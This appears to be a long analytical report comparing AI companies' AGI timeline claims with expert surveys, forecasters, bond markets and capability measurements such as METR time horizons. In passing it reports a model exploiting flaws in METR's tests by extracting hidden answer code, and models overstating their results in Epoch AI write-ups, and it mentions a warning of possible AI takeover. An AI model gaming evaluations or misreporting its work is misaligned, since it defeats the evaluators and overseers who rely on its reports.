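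A record of past predictions can mislead more by what it counts as a miss than by which predictions it includes. AGIRecord, an online archive of AI predictions, lists Legg's 2011 forecast as incorrect because human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2018. But Legg had given only a 10% chance that it would arrive by then, so he thought it probably wouldn't.

Developers and skeptics also tend to make different kinds of statement. In an older study of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala separate plans, which claim that a particular approach will succeed if somebody tries it, from statements about problems with an approach or about the whole field. OpenAI's statement about a research intern is a plan, while most of what Marcus and LeCun say is about problems. Plans usually come with dates, unlike statements about problems, so a scorecard that accepts only dated predictions will mostly record developers'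 failures, while one that lists things AI supposedly couldn't do will mostly record skeptics' failures.

People also remember the misses that suit them. Amodei's 90% prediction has become a standard example of hype, while few people mention Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, which came true.

Todd's scoring is broader than these lists and covers forecasts over about 18 months. Todd found that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen, which fits Greenblatt's estimate for the code prediction. Applied to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast, which looked about two years ahead, the rule would put powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2031. But Todd derived it from short-range predictions about things the companies were already building, and errors on a much harder goal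 could easily be larger.

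## Do forecasters without a financial stake give later dates?

If commercial interest makes developers' dates earlier, people without that interest should give later ones. Large panels of experts name dates about two decades later than the developers do. But some people who aren't paid by a developer now expect very powerful AI about as soon as Anthropic does, and a small change in the question can affect a forecast more than who employs the forecaster.

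### The survey of published researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace's group surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Some work for AI developers, so not all respondents are disinterested, but most have no connection with the three companies whose dates are in question.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in the 2022 survey. They also gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027. A critic can therefore cite the survey against Anthropic's date, but Anthropic can reply that even these researchers thought something similar was possible by then.

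The same researchers' date for the full automation of labor was 69 years later than their date for AI that beats people at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the difference partly to the time employers need to adopt new machines. But AI Impacts's definition of full automation requires only that machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, and an AI that beats people at every task would seem to meet it. Most of the 69 years therefore probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

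A second oddity appears in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Researchers gave a 25% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by the early 2030s, yet their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. These estimates can't both be right, because "everything" includes AI research.

The headline year also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment calls.

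These researchers' poor forecasting record weakens their later dates as evidence against the developers. In 2022 they expected AI to start writing simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so within a year or two. More than 1,000 researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but OpenAI's system solved one 21 months after the survey.

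### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It covers computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry, and "superforecasters", who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. A separate sample represents the public. Panelists take the work fairly seriously, with experts spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

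The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that LEAP collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Under LEAP's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it slightly earlier, in 2047.

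The phrase "if it happened" makes the dates look earlier than they are. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, so their overall chance by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. By 2050 it is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians from a whole panel is only approximate.)

A different LEAP question produced much shorter timelines. In 2025 the panel considered three scenarios for 2030, and the average expert gave 23% to the "rapid" one, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer by itself and does years of research in days or weeks. That is about the same probability as the other question implies for AGI by 2039. However, panelists were estimating what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, and the institute reported those shares as probabilities.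 The rapid scenario could also be the best match without everything in it happening.

LEAP had no AGI median earlier than its 2026 one, but it asked twice how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These increases are modest given how quickly AI improved in that period.

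The panel has also underestimated AI progress on questions with early deadlines. Todd, a panelist, forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Most panelists forecast a lower score. AI had already scored 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by December AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, but Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Panelists did better on the economy, where most correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who is wrong about mathematics scores may still be right that AI will take decades to master every office job.

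### Comparing industry with everyone else

LEAP allows a more direct test of the financial explanation, because 76 of its original experts came from industry, including 20 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In the first three rounds, the institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. If a stake in AI strongly distorted forecasts, the industry group's forecasts should have differed from the others. But the group is small, only about a quarter of it came from the leading companies, and private survey answers don't raise a company's share price.

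Anthropic's own employees expect faster AI progress than the US public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

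That gap is large, but it can't be attributed to money because other differences could also explain it. Anthropic's staff own or hope to own shares, but they also chose to work there, use the newest models, and do work that suits AI. Of Anthropic's staff, 59% say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. People who see such speed-ups every day have a reason besides money to expect more. A fairer test would compare Anthropic's researchers with academics who use the same models as often.

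The closest evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports 25 interviews with leading researchers at companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical that AI would improve itself explosively, but they still took the risk seriously, since 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews are enough to show that the two groups differ, but too few to estimate by how many years.

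### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Hobbyist and professional AI forecasters give much earlier dates than the expert panels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median AGI date on Metaculus, where anyone can submit a forecast, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The questions set a lower bar than most definitions of AGI because they need criteria that a referee can check. The same work puts forecasts of this type at five years from 2025, or about 2030, which suggests that the crowd's date had moved slightly later by early 2026. Executives were also talking less about AGI in those months.

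The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts specific milestones, such as when AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They had added two ways of estimating the programmer milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one on revenue, because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can do the whole job.

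Three months later they moved their dates sharply earlier. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

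The forecasters are independent of Anthropic, but they changed their minds because of an outside evaluation of the company's internal data. Their update is therefore hard to place in this comparison.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of that evaluation, which concerns the automation of AI research, but thinks people are overreacting to it. Many people with long timelines already grant that AI may automate its own research. They doubt that it would then master other fields, because it might still lack the data, and evidence about research at Anthropic doesn't address that doubt. This disagreement could separate two forecasters' dates by decades even if neither had a financial stake.

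Short-term accuracy doesn't settle which group to trust. Participants in an open survey by the AI Futures Project had a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, and their forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were about right, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants with short and long timelines scored about equally well. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found a similar result for a 2022 tournament of 169 people. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, although they had continued to disagree about the long-term danger from AI after months of argument.

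### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a test that doesn't depend on asking anyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, pointed out that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

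Because long-term interest rates were low in early 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI, whether safe or disastrous, within 30 years.

The test can detect whether investors are confident that AGI is near, but it can easily miss a belief that there is a minority chance of it. With impatience of 1% a year, ordinary growth of 2%, no risk of extinction and a middle term of 1, a 30-year bond pays 3%. If investors became certain that AGI would arrive in ten years and raise growth to 10% from then on, the rate would rise to about 8.3%. If they thought this only 20% likely, the rate would rise to about 3.6%, because they would still want bonds as protection in case AGI didn't arrive and they were poorer. Government borrowing or changes in inflation risk can easily move rates by as much as that 0.6-point rise.

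*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth was closer, yields should have risen.

So bond investors, who have money at stake in their forecasts, didn't seem to share the developers' expectations in those years. But they may not have been paying attention. Anyone who disagreed with them couldn't easily correct the price, because betting against 30-year bonds can lose money for years before it pays off, and the winnings would be worthless if AI killed everyone. The two studies also predate the rapid progress of 2026. Heavy borrowing to build data centers now makes the test harder to interpret, because it can raise rates even if lenders expect nothing more than useful software.

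### Christiano, Hinton, Patel and Erdil

Forecasts by prominent people outside the AI developers vary about as much as the survey results do. The four best known of these people all have some ties to the industry.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, called for a pause in November 2026. He said AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. This is a warning about what could happen, not a median date for AGI, but it assumes extremely capable systems by 2027. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, a role that carries no shares. He is unlikely to have called for a pause to raise the value of either company.

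Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of work is 2040. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work and makes training environments for AI models, so a near date would suit the company very well. If incentives explained these dates, Erdil's would be earlier than Christiano's, but it is later. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Mechanize's backers included Patel, Jeff Dean of Google and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic. Patel therefore has a small financial interest in the industry too, including in Mechanize, and Erdil's date is ten years later than Patel's.

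Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In May of that year he estimated that AI smarter than people was five to twenty years away, but "without much confidence". That range, 2028 to 2043, includes both Patel's date and Erdil's. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, a smaller developer of language models.

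### Shared circles and funders

Forecasters who don't draw a salary from an AI developer aren't necessarily independent. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024. Google DeepMind relied on Epoch AI's research for its argument about 2030, and many independent forecasters use the same figures. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded Epoch AI, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't mean that anyone ordered a forecast. Two of the three funded groups also produced the late dates of 2047 and 2050, so the funding can't have had a very consistent effect.

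Self-selection is a bigger problem. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 is unlikely to found either an AGI company or an organization that updates its AI timelines every quarter. People who answer voluntary surveys about AI progress are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Early dates are therefore common among full-time AI forecasters for reasons unrelated to money or evidence.

People who follow AI less closely can be biased toward later dates. An economist or a computer vision researcher may have last tried a leading model six months ago, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing in 2026. Experts may also give later dates partly because a date in the 2050s sounds more responsible than one in 2028.

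### The size of the gap

The closest matches between the developers' dates and outside estimates give very different answers.

| Developer's statement | Outside estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, 2025: Exceptional AGI "plausible" by 2030 | LEAP experts, spring 2026: about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 | Little clear conflict |
| Hassabis, March 2025: AGI in 2030 to 2035 | Metaculus, 2025: about 2030, with a lower bar | None, or outsiders slightly earlier |
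| Hassabis, October 2026: AGI in roughly 2028 to 2029 | LEAP experts, spring 2026: 2050, if it arrives this century | About 20 years |
| OpenAI, 2026: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Outsiders up to a year earlier, for a stronger system |

Broad expert panels give dates about 20 years later than the most optimistic executives do. Part of that gap comes from LEAP's requirement that AI excel in every non-physical occupation, and part from asking in spring instead of autumn, but those two differences probably don't explain all of it. Among people who follow AI as closely as the developers do, the gap is a few years at most, and in November 2026 some expected automated research sooner than OpenAI was promising.

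The larger divide is between people who work on or closely follow frontier AI, who tend to give earlier dates, and people who don't. Christiano and most of the LEAP panel fall on opposite sides of it, though neither has a product to sell. If commercial interest alone explained the dates, the divide would be between people inside the industry and people outside it. A financial motive could still explain a few years of an executive's optimism, but it can't easily explain twenty, since people who are asking the companies to stop also give early dates.

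## Public measurements of AI capability compared with the dates

Anyone can check how quickly AI has improved so far, though forecasters disagree by decades about the future. The best-known measure, from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, is the length of task a model can complete, which is easier to compare with a company's AGI date than an ordinary test score is. On this measure, and on most tests with checkable answers, AI has improved faster than the long-run trend as of 2025 would have suggested. Models do much worse on work that needs judgment, and hardly anyone has measured how fast they are improving at it.

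### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has this form:

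chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its time horizon. The parameter k describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports the task length at which that chance is 80%.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026 and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Those two points imply a k of about 0.85. The curve gives the model a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 32% chance of completing one that takes a person 40 hours. It would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, but that figure might matter most to an employer who wanted to leave a model unsupervised.

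A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

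METR also bases its human times on people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code might do a "16-hour" task in much less time, so the horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's work the model can replace.

### The measurements from 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024. The old test set had given 109 days from 2024, so part of the faster growth came from the choice of tasks.

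The measurements then rose faster than even people who work with them expected. Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier forecast Google DeepMind cited in its safety paper, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

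The estimates have also become much less precise. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January collection and estimated the times for the rest.

Cheating by models makes their time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. If horizons double every 105 days, going from 11 hours to 270 would take about 16 months.

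In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. A work week was at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. But most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, so the week is a rough figure.

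*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, suggests that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. After allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the reanalysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

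Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, so the pace of growth over the next two years was partly due to gains in the range where less improvement was needed.

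That doesn't explain the recent pace, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of an hour, which is past the easy stretch. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about 13 months later, which is four doublings, or one about every 100 days.

### Extrapolating to a year of work

Suppose a model counts as capable of year-long work if it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 2,000 hours. Getting there from 16 hours in March 2026 requires a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. If each doubling takes 105 days, which is close to the recent pace, models would reach 2,000 hours around March 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, they would reach it around April 2030.

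| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 2,000-hour tasks at 50% success | 2,000-hour tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January revision, from 2024 | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| 105 days | Close to the recent pace | March 2028 | November 2028 |
| 131 days | METR's January revision, from 2023 | September 2028 | July 2029 |
| 7 months | The original trend from 2019 | April 2030 | August 2031 |

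The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. March 2028 becomes June 2028 if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, and September 2027 if it was 55 hours.

All of these dates assume that the trend continues unbroken well beyond what METR can now measure. They also concern clean, well-specified technical work. METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic grader, while most jobs involve other people, changing goals and results that no program can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter, catching up would take nearly seven more doublings, or about two years at 105 days each.

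The best single observation since March, a figure of "about a work week", doesn't show whether the fast or the slow trend is right. Starting from 16 hours, doubling every 105 days would give about 80 hours by late November, and doubling every seven months would give about 35, so the figure is closer to the slow trend. But METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and its 16 hours was a minimum, so the comparison is weak evidence. The 3.6-month estimate is better evidence because it draws on many more models.

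### Training compute since 2025

Google DeepMind's argument for 2030 depends on the compute used in the largest training runs continuing to grow about fourfold a year. Outsiders now mostly have to guess how much compute these runs use. Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total compute supply that Mythos took roughly 1e27 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP three years earlier. Fourfold annual growth would bring that to about 1.3e27, so Mythos seems to be close to the trend.

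The 2e29 FLOP training run that Sevilla and colleagues considered feasible for 2030 would require another 200-fold increase in compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, that will take 3.8 years, until early 2030. If Greenblatt's guess is off by a factor of two, the date moves by only six months. Anthropic's large computing commitments suggest that the company expects the growth to continue.

If compute grew no faster than before, something else must have made time horizons grow faster from 2024 onward. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January revision, attributes much of the change to reinforcement learning, which started as a tiny share of training and could therefore grow much faster than total compute. In a hypothetical example, a developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its compute increases the amount 50-fold without buying more chips, but can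 then at most double that share. The post therefore predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

The slowdown hadn't appeared by November. A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, the same rate given in the post. The argument is still a good reason to take the seven-month row of the table seriously, because total compute is growing no faster than it was when that row matched the trend.

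### Other tests and the results in mathematics

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, is useful because it doesn't depend on timing people. A single benchmark stops being informative once models score near 100%, but Epoch AI can keep adding harder ones to the index. In April 2026 Anthropic published its own version, which includes internal tests. Mythos Preview scored far above the straight line that fit Anthropic's earlier models. Depending on where Anthropic placed the bend in the trend, its models' scores were rising either 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast as before. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend line.

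METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate, which suggests that Mythos wasn't just an outlier. But we can't use the ECI to predict when AGI will arrive, however steeply it rises, because no score on it corresponds to human ability.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player, human or AI, can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

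The difference between 70.3% and 100% matters when comparing AI with a definition of AGI, because human players didn't need anyone to adapt the test for them. But a company using the model for real work would adapt its software to suit it. By either score, models went from almost complete failure to near-human performance in eight months on a test meant to measure the learning of new skills.

Progress in mathematics was even more surprising. The Navier–Stokes solution in September and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November were both found with AI. Also in November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system, running an Anthropic model that the public can't use, found the proof on the third day of a run, and a proof-checking program certified it. Several famous problems, including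 P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture, were still open at the end of November.

These results are relevant to Anthropic's dates because Amodei gives proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do. In that one respect, AI has already met the standard, earlier than nearly all outside forecasters expected. Mathematics is also the field where a computer can most easily check an answer, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes, and developers can train it on an unlimited supply of problems. History, management and most experimental science lack these advantages.

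### Research that a computer can't grade

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had clearly improved at designing tests, since METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks and no doubling time for them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long doubted that benchmarks reflect real work, welcomed the tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

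Two studies tested more directly whether AI can do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently found, which the models hadn't seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of the ability to invent one.

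*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since July. Still, the agents seem to have failed in the same way as in METR's and Epoch AI's tests. They could run experiments but were poor at deciding which were worth running and what the results meant.

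This weakness is a problem for the nearest dates, several of which depend on AI speeding up AI research, but it may not rule them out. If people choose the questions and AI does a hundred times more experiments, research could still go much faster, at least until people run out of good questions or the company runs out of compute.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI

OpenAI's November report on its own researchers, *The jagged frontier*, offers a check on METR's figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. If agents succeed slightly less than half the time at tasks of about three hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is a bit under three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Udinmwen also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of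 checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues that the difference discredits the best-known forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons at 80% success. According to Faisal's summary, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart and the ECI were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates did, so the gap was widening.

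Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the difference. They compare real work with an extrapolation from the ECI, not with METR's measurements of the same models. Some real assignments are also impossible, perhaps because the request was muddled or the idea was wrong. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would look very short even if it were very capable. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published much less data, is far ahead of the other two.

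The 50% figures are less sensitive to impossible tasks, but they still differ by a factor of about 13. That is nearly four doublings, or 13 months at 105 days each. If AI improved as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, the dates in the extrapolation table would be about a year too early for OpenAI's researchers. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, the delay would be longer.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from a different workplace, Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores. As an AI research group, Epoch AI may well have stricter standards than most employers, but all of the developers' definitions of AGI require work at least this good.

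### Productivity trials and economic effects

A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still make employees faster. The best early evidence on this comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

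By early 2026 that result was out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that recent models do speed up programmers, but the trial had become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a good measure of their speed. Because the missing tasks were the ones where people expected AI to help most, METR thinks the true speedup was larger than the raw data showed.

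No trustworthy controlled study has yet measured how much the models of late 2026 speed up skilled work. The mistaken beliefs in the first trial are a reason to be cautious about surveys, including the one in which most of Anthropic's staff said AI let them finish tasks in a quarter of the time or less. But there is little doubt about the direction of change. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Over a working year, that would exceed most of their salaries. An AI company pays less than the list price for its own models, but it wouldn't use scarce computing power this way if the agents were useless.

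AI's effects on the wider economy are small so far. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in $100 billion a year, about 0.2% of what the world's workers earn. If AI could already do most economically valuable work at or above human level, as OpenAI's definition of AGI requires, customers would presumably pay much more for it.

Economic figures are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because firms take years to reorganize around a new technology. Even if a system met every definition of AGI tomorrow, GDP might not change noticeably for some time. Low revenue is therefore fairly good evidence that AGI isn't here yet, but weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2040.

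### Each date compared with the trends

None of the developers defined AGI as a time horizon or a benchmark score, so comparing their dates with these measurements takes some judgment. The table uses the 105-day doubling time as the recent pace.

| Statement | Most relevant measurement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's submission: powerful AI "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Famous theorems proved, but no model meets Epoch AI's employee standard | Behind for 2026; 2027 would need faster progress than the recent pace |
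| Anthropic's announcement: "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Month-long technical tasks by March 2027 at the recent pace | Behind |
| Anthropic's submission: built before January 2029 | Technical tasks of a year or more by then at the recent pace, about three months at the older one | On course only at the recent pace |
| Shah and colleagues: "plausible" by 2030 | Compute on trend, time horizons above the 2025 trend | On course or ahead |
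| Dragan and colleagues: "within the coming years" | No date to test | Undecidable |
| Amodei, January 2026: "decent chance" within one to two years | Year-long technical tasks in March 2028 at the recent pace | Undecidable, because a missed date wouldn't refute it |
| Amodei, June 2026: "likely" after one or two more years of scaling | The same extrapolation | On course for technical work, unknown for other fields |
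| OpenAI: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Year-long tasks by then on METR's trend, two-week tasks on OpenAI's own work | On course by METR's tasks, doubtful by OpenAI's |

Anthropic's expectation for early 2027 is more plausible than the verdict suggests on one part of its definition, unsupervised work on tasks lasting days or weeks. At the recent pace, the 50% horizon would reach around 180 hours by March 2027, more than four working weeks, and the 80% horizon would reach nearly one week. That would roughly meet this part of the definition for well-specified technical tasks. The Nobel Prize standard looks much harder to meet, since in November no model met even the standard of an ordinary employee at Epoch AI. Reaching it within four months would take a much sharper acceleration than any public measurement has shown.

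The 105-day extrapolation reaches year-long tasks in March 2028, the same month as OpenAI's target, but this coincidence makes the target look better supported than it is. At the same pace, a horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's real research would grow to about 80 hours by March 2028. An agent with an even chance of completing a two-week research project by itself would be very valuable, but OpenAI decides whether it would count as "a true automated AI researcher". OpenAI wrote in September that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue, and models were weakest at this part of research in METR's and Epoch AI's tests.

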